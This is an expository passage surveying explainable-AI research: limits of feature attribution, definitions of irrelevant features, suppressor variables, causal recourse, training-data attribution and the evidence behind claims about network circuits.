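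Many people use a feature's score to guess what would happen if that feature changed. A borrower with a negative score for income may conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be worthless, and the proof doesn't depend on how relevance is defined. In one of the paper's examples, researchers studying cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria "had no effect" on the survival measure.

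The user's question can be treated as a hypothesis test. Under the first hypothesis, raising the feature slightly from its present value raises the model's output, and under the second, it lowers the output. The user sees only the scores and must choose between the hypotheses, possibly by tossing a coin. Specificity is the probability of choosing correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing correctly when the second is true. Each is the worst-case probability over all models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 for each, and guessing at any other fixed rate also gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1.

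The theorem covers every scoring method with two properties, which both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. For all such methods,

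specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so in the worst case the user does no better than by guessing.

The proof uses two models with opposite behaviour and the same score. Suppose a model uses only income, which ranges from €0 to €100,000, with all incomes equally likely in the baseline. The applicant earns €50,000. Model A's output rises between €45,000 and €55,000, model B's falls over the same range, and both output 0.5 at €50,000. Outside that range, each curve is shaped so that its average over all incomes is 0.3. By completeness, income must score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models, so you can't tell from the score whether a small raise would help or hurt. If the models have other inputs that they ignore, income still scores 0.2, by linearity.

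Conversely, income can get different scores in two models that behave identically near €50,000, because the scores depend on what each model does for people with incomes far from €50,000.

### Where the theorem applies

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. They also assume that the family of possible models includes any curve made of a few straight pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour most scoring methods recover correctly. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the applicant's own input. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes, but may be wrong about larger ones.

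The theorem also doesn't cover the loan model, whose features have only two values, and this model's scores can be informative. With fair coins, if adding a guarantor alone would not get the applicant the loan, the guarantor feature's score cannot be lower than −5/24, whatever the model. The applicant's score for that feature is −7/24, which proves that a guarantor would have got her the loan. A score of −1/12 would be compatible with either answer.

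A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the bad models ever occur. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the score did not match the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments to check whether scores could predict which direction of change in a feature raised the model's output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The eight datasets were five tables (wines, credit approvals, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test cases. The networks reached average accuracies of 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down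 by as much as 10% of its range, evaluating the model 20 times per feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, across 40 cut-offs for reading the scores. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing. Poor results occurred even with accurate networks, such as those for wine and handwritten digits, which were right on 100% and 99% of test examples.

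In practice, it is better to query the model directly than to use the scores. We can test whether a feature matters near an input by changing it at random several times and looking at the outputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an output change of more than 1% when one feature moves by up to 5%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' bound, five evaluations detect such a change with a probability of about 92% and never give a false positive. For ten features that can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the test needs roughly 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

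The refused applicant needs only the value of f(1,1,0), but the lender would have to run the model for her. Deletion tests, a common way of checking scores, also involve changing inputs and rerunning the model.

### What a score of zero means

A feature can score 0 and still determine the prediction, as the student's honours status did. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several definitions of an irrelevant feature and treats them as different scientific questions, not as competing estimates of one quantity.

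Their definitions describe a whole population or a whole function, so they suit questions about the lender's overall practice better than questions about a single refusal. If we assume again that the six combinations in the data are equally common, and take the lender's decision as the outcome, we can ask whether the guarantor is irrelevant.

| Definition | The guarantor is irrelevant if | Under f | Under g |
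|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never depends on it | no | yes |
| Marginal statistical | knowing it alone doesn't help predict the decision | no | no |
| Conditional statistical | it adds no information once the job and record are known | yes | yes |
| Risk-based | the best possible predictions are as good without it | yes | yes |
| Causal | assigning guarantors to people wouldn't change how often the lender approves | no | yes |

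The causal row assumes that getting a guarantor wouldn't alter anyone's credit record. Only the functional and causal definitions distinguish f from g here.

Raskutti and colleagues prove when some of these definitions agree. The functional and conditional definitions agree if the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature is redundant given the others, and some technical conditions hold. The lender's town breaks the second requirement, since no one without a good record has a guarantor. The risk-based and conditional definitions agree if the family of prediction rules is rich enough and the measure of error rewards getting all the probabilities right. Squared error isn't enough, because it can only detect effects on the average outcome.

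The marginal and causal definitions agree if a feature's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Even then, a feature can score zero and still have large effects on individuals. For example, a lender might approve only applicants who have exactly one of two features, each assigned by a separate flip of a fair coin. Half of the applicants with the first feature get a loan, and so do half of those without it, so the feature is irrelevant by both definitions. But changing it would reverse the decision for every applicant. It is also highly relevant by the conditional definition, because anyone who knows the second feature needs only the first to predict the decision.

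A SHAP score of 0 matches none of these definitions in general. If the model never uses a feature, its interventional score is 0 for every input. But a feature that the model does use can also score 0 for a single input, as in the student example, because its positive and negative effects can cancel.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that any measure of importance should at least satisfy the conditional definition, scoring a feature 0 exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Shapley values can fail this requirement. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6, but a Shapley-based measure of predictive importance still gave the other feature a score above zero, which would be a false discovery in a study of what predicts a disease.

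The same requirement would serve the refused applicant badly. In the lender's town, knowing whether an applicant has a guarantor doesn't help predict the decision once the job and the record are known. The guarantor would therefore have to score 0 under both f and g, even though under f a guarantor would have got her the loan.

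## Whether the question concerns the model or the world

"The model used the guarantor" can mean at least three things: that the model's output depends on whether the applicant has a guarantor, that having a guarantor carries information about the target (for a lender, whether the applicant repays), or that getting a guarantor makes an applicant more likely to repay. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

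In the lender's town, guarantors sign only for people who pay their bills. Having a guarantor is therefore a good sign of repayment, even if the lender uses the rival model g = x3, which ignores guarantors. If the refused applicant's uncle signs for her out of kindness, the loan model f will approve her, but she will be no more likely to pay her bills.

### A large weight on pure noise

A model's output can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss two small examples. In Example A, the target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has two features:

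x1 = y + η1, x2 = η2

The noise terms η1 and η2 follow normal distributions with mean 0, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c. The second feature is pure noise and independent of y. But if the noise terms are correlated, x2 reveals part of the noise in x1, and a model can subtract it. The best estimate of η1 from x2 is (c·s1/s2)·x2, so the optimal score is proportional to x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are

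w1 = α, w2 = −α·c·s1/s2, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²)

If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The weight on the uninformative feature, x2, is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on the informative one, x1. The best classifier that uses only x1 is right 87% of the time. Adding x2 raises this to 97%, although x2 alone is no better than chance.

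Statisticians call features like x2 suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it given the other feature. By the definitions in the previous section, it is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant.

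In Example B, x1 = y − x2, where x2 is again independent of y. The optimal score is x1 + x2, which equals y exactly. Even the question of whether this output depends on x2 has two versions, with different answers. If someone edits x2 in the input and leaves x1 alone, the score changes by the same amount. If x2 changes in the world, x1 changes by the opposite amount and the score stays the same.

### The statistical association property

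Haufe and colleagues use these examples to test methods that score features. A method has the statistical association property if it marks a feature as important only when that feature is statistically associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Here eⱼ is the score of feature xⱼ. A method can meet the condition and still give an associated feature a score of 0.

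Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what popular methods return in Example A. With the variances and correlation above, some of the results are:

| Method | What the numbers mean | x1 | x2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the score | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, interventional | contributions for the input (1, 1) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
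| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error after setting the feature's weight to 0 | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Nearest counterfactual | changes that take the input (−1, 0) to the decision boundary | +0.49 | −0.50 |
| Pattern | covariance of the feature with the score | above 0 | 0 |

Only Pattern has the property. Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that lack it also includes LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots (which show the average output for each value of a feature), and LRP and DTD, which pass relevance backwards through a network. Anchors also failed in the 2021 paper's simulations.

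Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help, since Wilming and colleagues give a setting in which the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Switching to the observational version of SHAP, which accounts for correlations in the data, doesn't help either. If SHAP fixes x2 first, x2 gets no credit, because knowing x2 alone doesn't change the expected score. But once x1 is fixed, learning x2 does change it, and SHAP averages over both orders, so x2 still gets some credit.

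Marginal plots, a measure called FIRM and one version of the Shapley value based on explained variance also score the suppressor 0. Pattern, marginal plots and FIRM do so because they measure how the model's output varies with a feature across the actual data. They therefore can't distinguish f from g, which give the same output for everyone in the lender's files.

### Do the purposes need the property?

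Haufe and colleagues' argument against current methods has two premises:

1. People use feature scores to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to find out what to change in the world, and all these purposes require the statistical association property.
2. Popular scoring methods lack the property.

They conclude that these methods don't reliably serve these purposes.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since one counterexample shows that a method lacks the property. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors occur widely in real data, while the 2021 paper calls their practical effect hard to estimate. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only a linear problem, with a suppressor perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

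The first premise is more doubtful. It is most convincing when an expert uses the scores to judge a model. A doctor may see that a diagnosis relied heavily on age, and know that age has nothing to do with the disease. The doctor may then mistake this fact about the model for a claim about the disease, and reject a model that works properly.

Debugging often requires only the fact about the model. Haufe and colleagues concede this for a developer who wants to remove unused features, but it also applies to one who wants to know what could break. Suppose that after deployment the two noise terms in Example A stop being correlated, perhaps because someone replaced a sensor. The model keeps subtracting x2, which now only adds noise, and its accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below what x1 alone would give. A developer relying on a method that scored x2 at 0 would not have seen this risk.

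Discrimination is a harder case. Suppose men list more experience on their CVs than equally skilled women, and a hiring model uses sex to correct for this. Sex is then a suppressor, and a method with the property would score it 0. But changing only the sex on an application could reverse the decision, and Liu and Lorini's definition of bias tests for such reversals. Haufe and colleagues are right that a weight on sex doesn't show whether the model exploits a difference between the sexes or removes one. A regulator would need to know both that the weight exists and what it does.

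Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs to know about the model rather than the world. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a person refused entry to an event because a model predicts a high risk of Covid, partly from a spurious association with their country of origin. To contest the refusal, the person needs to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk for another country of origin, regardless of how origin actually affects infection.

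For scientific discovery, the property can even be too strict. A disease might affect only people with exactly one of two gene variants, just as the lender in the earlier example approves only people with exactly one of two features. If each person has an independent 50% chance of carrying each variant, a method with the property cannot mark either variant as important, although together they determine who falls ill. Haufe and colleagues themselves give a disease related to a complex interaction of genetic factors as an example of a possible discovery. Cases where neither variant alone is associated with the disease are probably rare, but they show that discovery doesn't strictly require the property. Finding targets for intervention doesn't require it either, since changing one variant would change every person's outcome.

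Still, a high score from one of these methods doesn't by itself show that the feature is associated with the target, let alone that it affects the target. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) had already argued that the right choice between the two versions of SHAP depends on the application.

### Recourse as an action in the world

Most people who are refused a loan want to know what to do next. Algorithmic recourse is the process of getting an unfavourable automated decision reversed. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the model would approve, but not what the applicant could do to match it.

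Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the gap with a lender that approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000 scores $200,000 and is rejected. Counterfactual explanations that change one feature at a time would tell her that she needed a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her savings, which would be enough for approval. Calculating the raise she needs therefore requires knowing how salary affects savings, as well as knowing the model's rule.

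To calculate how much less, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature in terms of its causes and an unobserved background factor U. Here the equation is savings = 0.3 × salary + U. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from her present situation: U = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500.
2. Apply the action, a salary of $85,000.
3. Recompute whatever the action affects: her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000.

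Her total is now 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. In general, if v is the person's present input, h the model and v_A the input that results from a set of actions A, the recourse problem is to

minimise cost(A) subject to h(v_A) ≠ h(v)

where the actions must be feasible and the resulting input plausible. Advice taken straight from a counterfactual is generally certain to produce the promised input only if the features it changes don't affect any others. Otherwise it may demand too much, as here, or fail. Karimi and colleagues' example of failure is a rice grower who moves a paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. The move also lowers the temperature, and the predicted yield may not improve at all.

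They also distinguish features a person can act on from features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. In the lender's town, having a guarantor is of the second kind for anyone without a relative willing to overlook a bad record. Although f would still approve (1,1,0), the refused applicant can't reach that profile just by asking for a guarantor if guarantors insist on a good record. She has to repair her record first, and then she no longer needs a guarantor.

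On a German credit dataset, the method advised one man to wait a year and ask for $800 less credit, while the nearest counterfactual required him to wait six years. Across 50 people, counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. These comparisons are only as reliable as the causal model, whose equations the researchers estimated by linear regression.

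The method requires the full causal graph and its equations, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes. Karimi and colleagues admit that the graph and equations are rarely known, but argue that any advice about actions makes causal assumptions. Advice that ignores causes in effect assumes that features don't influence one another, or that people can keep everything else about their lives fixed without effort.

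### Changing the score without changing the outcome

Even perfect recourse in this sense only changes the decision. In another of König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup's examples, a hospital admits visitors whom a model classifies as unlikely to have Covid. The model relies on symptoms, so a visitor can get in by taking cough drops while remaining just as infectious. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the actual risk.

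They call the first result acceptance and the second improvement, and argue that recourse should aim for improvement. Their method looks for the cheapest action a such that

P(y = 1 after a | the person's present features) ≥ γ

where y = 1 is the good outcome itself and γ is a chosen level of confidence. Such advice involves only causes of the outcome. With a suitable predictor, it also leads to acceptance with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the score needed for approval. For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5 this is 0.9.

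In an experiment on partly simulated data about programmers, counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' method recommended only changes to the applicant's GitHub profile, such as adding more commits. Almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort. But its advice usually still worked when the researchers replaced the model with an equally accurate one trained on the same data, while the GitHub advice usually didn't.

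The low-effort advice also becomes less effective when many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated a college that retrains its admissions model after some rejected applicants have acted on its advice. Under the retrained model, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for applicants who had followed counterfactual or ordinary causal advice, but didn't change for those who had followed improvement-focused advice.

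Advice about real causes can fail in this way too. In one constructed example, the model accepts applicants with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified. People with neither a degree nor much GitHub activity are rejected and advised to get a degree. They tend to lack another, unobserved quality, so only 18% of them are qualified once they have the degree. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, fewer than half of all degree holders in it are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

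### Is it all causal inference?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that explainable AI as a whole is "causality in disguise". The paper sorts explanatory questions into three groups:

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Data ("what?") | What explains the distribution of the data? What factors generate it? |
| Model ("how?") | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
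| Decision ("why?") | Why this decision for this input? Why would it differ for another input? |

Two theorems support the position. The first is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The second is that it is necessary, because any other causal model gets at least one wrong.

Both results depend heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. The paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so this model is, unsurprisingly, sufficient. The second theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is nearly the conclusion. Karimi replies that the theorems define an ideal, much as statisticians compare classifiers with the best possible one even though they never have it.

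That is a fair defence of the theorems, but they don't show that every explanatory question needs a causal model of the world. Karimi warns in the proof that without causal information, a hidden common cause can distort the apparent effect of inputs on outputs. This is a serious problem for someone who only has records of past decisions, but someone who can run the model sets the inputs directly, so no hidden cause can distort the result. A trained model is itself a causal system, and an unusually convenient one to study, because its developers have all the equations.

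The position is much stronger for questions about the world, on which Karimi largely agrees with Haufe and colleagues. Karimi also concedes that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge a person needs depends on their goal. Even unlimited observational data are often consistent with several causal graphs, so Karimi recommends approximate models that users help to correct.

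However, the three groups don't quite separate questions about the model from questions about the world. Karimi classes both "How can I change my loan rejection?" and the question of why the decision would differ for another input as questions about the decision. For the refused applicant, running f on the other seven inputs answers the second question, but the answer to the first also depends on whether anyone in town would sign for her.

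## Which training examples and internal parts the decision depended on

So far, the applicant has asked about changes to her input. She could also ask which past borrowers' data shaped the lender's model, or which part of the model produced her refusal. As before, both questions can be framed as changing one thing, rerunning the computation and comparing the outputs. For training data, though, rerunning the computation means training another model.

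### Leaving out a past borrower

Suppose the lender's records now include Ana, the only person of the previously missing type, (1,1,0). She had a job and a guarantor but no good record, and she repaid her loan. The training procedure considers only the rules f and g. It keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes on the records, or the simpler rule, g, if they tie. Since f and g agree about everyone else in the records, they would tie without Ana and the lender would use g, but with her included it uses f.

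Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the usual definition of influence. For a training example z and some measurement m of the trained model,

influence of z = m(trained on all the data) − m(trained on all the data except z)

If m is the decision about the neighbour, (1,1,0), where 1 means approval, Ana's influence is 1. If m is the decision about the refused applicant, (1,0,0), Ana's influence is 0, because both rules refuse the applicant. But Ana changes the reason for the refusal, since a guarantor would have helped under f but not under g. An influence score for the applicant's own decision can't show this.

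If the records contained two borrowers like Ana, leaving out just one would change nothing, so each would have an influence of 0. But leaving out both would mean the neighbour was refused the loan. The approval of (1,1,1) was overdetermined in the same way.

The counterpart of a contrastive reason is a minimal set of training examples whose removal changes the decision. The brittleness test, used in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), approximates the size of this set by counting how many of the most influential examples one has to remove before a prediction flips. The count can be too high, because a method that scores examples one at a time may give the lowest ranks to two examples that change the decision only when both are removed.

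### Predicting the result without retraining

Retraining once per example is usually too expensive, so researchers try to predict the result. The classic tool is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics and which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It measures how the output responds when an example counts very slightly less in training, and extrapolates to leaving the example out. With N training examples, the predicted change is

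change in m ≈ (1/N) · ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on the example, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the model's parameters. H is the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the parameters shift when the example is removed. The slope ∇m converts that shift into a change in the output.

Suppose a lender's model is one number, the repayment rate of ten past borrowers, eight of whom repaid. This rate, 0.8, minimises half the squared error, for which H is 1. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇ℓ is 0.8 − 0, so the formula predicts that leaving him out raises the estimate by 0.08. The actual rate without him is 8/9, a rise of 0.089. With a thousand borrowers, the two figures would be almost the same.

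The formula assumes that training finds a single best set of parameters. Neural networks have many equally good sets, and training often stops before it reaches any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) points out that H may then have no inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

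In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the usual influence-function calculations approximate the result of adjusting the finished model to do worse on one example, with penalties for changing its parameters and its outputs. The adjusted model can differ a lot from one retrained without the example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that researchers should separate the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use to estimate it.

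Andrew Ilyas and co-authors proposed datamodels in 2022. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output from the subset of the data it was trained on. Researchers fit this function by training many models on random subsets. In the linear version, each training example has one number, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers for the examples in the subset.

### The linear datamodeling score

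The standard test of such predictions, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for one test case.
3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, and average it over test cases.

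Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) raised the scores sharply by computing the influence function exactly, differentiating backwards through every step of the training run. For a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the training data removed, it scored 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instruction data, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. But each test case needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

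Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to spread that cost, since one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many test cases. These are their scores for 500 test cases, using their method SPELL and the exact method:

| Method | Backward passes | Photographs, 1% removed | Photographs, 5% removed | Children's stories, 1% removed | Children's stories, 5% removed |
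|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The near-perfect scores for stories cover only 2,048 examples used to fine-tune a model with 92 million parameters. They don't show which parts of its original training data mattered.

MAGE, a second method from the same paper, estimates the influences themselves far more accurately than SPELL does. With 100 passes on photographs, its relative error was 16%, against 78% for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. Test cases with large influences dominate the error, whereas the LDS counts every test case equally, so the better method depends on what one wants to know.

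Adding up scores also loses information about examples that work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. The groups have symmetrical roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and adding these values predicts an output of 1/2 for any two groups. The actual output is 1 for groups 1 and 3, and 0 for groups 1 and 2.

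### Noise from retraining

The scores of Ilyas and Engstrom and of Chen and colleagues share an important condition. The researchers fixed every source of randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the retrained models differed only because of the data. This fits a question about one particular model. The older question is how a newly trained model would behave on average, and Ilyas and Engstrom show why nobody can answer it perfectly for a single training run. If p is the prediction and m the result of a random run, then

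E[(p − m)²] = (p − E[m])² + Var(m)

A better method can shrink the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method.

In the loan example, suppose the procedure tosses a coin when f and g tie. Without Ana, half of the training runs produce f and half produce g. A single retraining would give either 0 or 1 for Ana's influence on the neighbour's decision, while the average over many retrainings is 1/2. The refused applicant faces one model, so holding the coin toss fixed seems right for her. A lender deciding whether to delete some records and train a new model needs the average.

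The effect of a single training example is often too small to distinguish from the randomness of training. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small classifiers on 150 images of digits and on 500 photographs. For each training image, they compared 50 snapshots of models trained with it to 50 of models trained without it, and tested whether its effect on each test image differed from zero. When every run started from new random weights, the average p-value was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the data varied, the averages were 0.03 and 0.49. Few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those pairs. One example's effect is probably even harder to detect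 in real training sets, which are much larger.

According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating one example's influence to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Suppose a predicted probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Measuring an example's average effect with a standard error of 0.05 points would then require training about 800 models with the example and 800 without it.

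Leaving out many examples at once produces larger effects, which is why the LDS uses subsets, but noise still lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write λ for the ratio of noise variance to signal variance and R for the number of retrainings averaged per subset. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is close to Spearman's in their tests,

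measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

They estimated λ for three tasks. The last two columns apply the formula to a perfect method, whose true score is 1.

| Task | λ | Measured score, one retraining | Measured score, five retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

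A score of 0.45 on photographs may thus come from a nearly perfect method or a mediocre one, depending on how the researchers handled randomness. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it, which lets them reproduce the usual five-retraining score with between a fifth and half as many retrainings.

Another response is to include the randomness in the question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the distribution of outputs over training runs that include an example with the distribution over runs that leave it out. In one of their simulations, removing a data point hardly changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs. *f-INE* (2025) similarly defines influence as how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. In the loan example, the useful answer is that without Ana, the neighbour's loan would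 depend on a coin toss.

### Changing a value inside the network

Experiments on a network's internal parts take much less computation, because the network is already trained. Suppose the lender's model is a network with three internal units. Unit H is on if the applicant has both a job and a guarantor, and units A and B each copy the credit record. The network approves if any of the three is on, so it computes f. Researchers call a unit's value on a given input its activation.

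The two main interventions on activations are ablation, which switches a unit off, and activation patching, which copies a unit's value from a run on one input into a run on another. For the refused applicant, all three units are off. If we run the network on her neighbour, (1,1,0), and copy his value of H into her run, the network approves her. This confirms that a guarantor would have helped and shows where in the network the guarantor takes effect.

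Ablation can mislead in the same way as leaving out one borrower. The cousin, (0,0,1), keeps his approval if we switch off either A or B alone, because the other is still on. The decision changes only if we switch off both. Large networks also have redundant pathways that compensate for an ablated part. Some researchers call this the hydra effect.

A circuit is a set of internal parts that is supposed to account for some behaviour. The usual test, faithfulness, is whether the network still behaves the same when everything outside the circuit is off. Several circuits can pass, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates with two units that both copy the input. The loan network adds H to that example:

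| Evidence | Circuits that fit it |
|---|---|
| Decisions on the six inputs in the lender's original data | {A}, {B}, {A, B}, {H, A}, {H, B}, {H, A, B} |
| Decisions on all eight inputs | {H, A}, {H, B}, {H, A, B} |
| The same, and decisions with A or B forced on | {H, A, B} |

The first row repeats the problem of f and g, since the circuit {A} computes g. Trying all eight inputs rules out {A} but leaves {H, A} and {H, B}. Preferring the smallest circuit, or the simplest by any other measure, doesn't separate these two, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing B on does separate them, because the network then approves everyone, while {H, A} leaves B out and so still predicts that some people are refused.

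A question is identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only one answer. Here, "which circuit produces the decisions?" is identifiable only with the evidence in the last row. With less evidence, we can only list every circuit that fits.

Trying every input is possible only for toy networks. Researchers usually test a circuit in a language model on a sample of prompts, and it may fail on others. A guarantee would require using a verifier to prove that the circuit and the full network agree on every input in some region, with the same limits on network size as before.

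### Matching a network to a description

Causal abstraction tests a description of the whole computation, so it goes further than finding a circuit. One description of the loan network has two variables, P for "job and guarantor" and R for "good record", and the loan is approved if either is true. To test this description, we pair each variable with some of the network's units. We then copy the value of R from one applicant's run into another's, both in the description and in the network. If the pairing is right, the description and the network should give the same decision.

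The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of possible input pairs for which the description and the network agree. It is 81% (52 of 64 pairs) when P is paired with H and R is paired with A alone. They disagree when the first applicant qualifies only through a good record and the second has no good record. The description then refuses, but the network approves because B is still on. If R is instead paired with A and B together, they agree for all 64 pairs.

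Two incompatible descriptions of the same network can both be highly accurate. *The Dead Salmons* cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among circuits that were both faithful and minimal. It also cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations for networks with random weights.

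### What a claim about a mechanism has to name

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a claim about a network's internals should specify three things: its estimand (the quantity being estimated), the interventions it is about, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. The claim "A is the unit that handles credit records" specifies none of them. A claim that specifies all three is "Switching off A alone or B alone leaves the decision the same on all eight inputs, so these tests don't favour either unit."

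They use Pearl's ladder of causation to match claims to evidence. Their example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal off this layer | The model uses this layer to decide |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
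| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change to the activations makes it refuse | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change works for other prompts |

Many claims about circuits rest on patching, which shows that changing some part is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the part is necessary, or that no other part would have the same effect. Similarly, when researchers steer a model by adding a fixed direction to its activations and it becomes, say, more polite, they show that the direction can control politeness. But the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not use it when it isn't being steered.

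In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. This figure is rough because few papers state an estimand, so the researchers had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a convention of the field.

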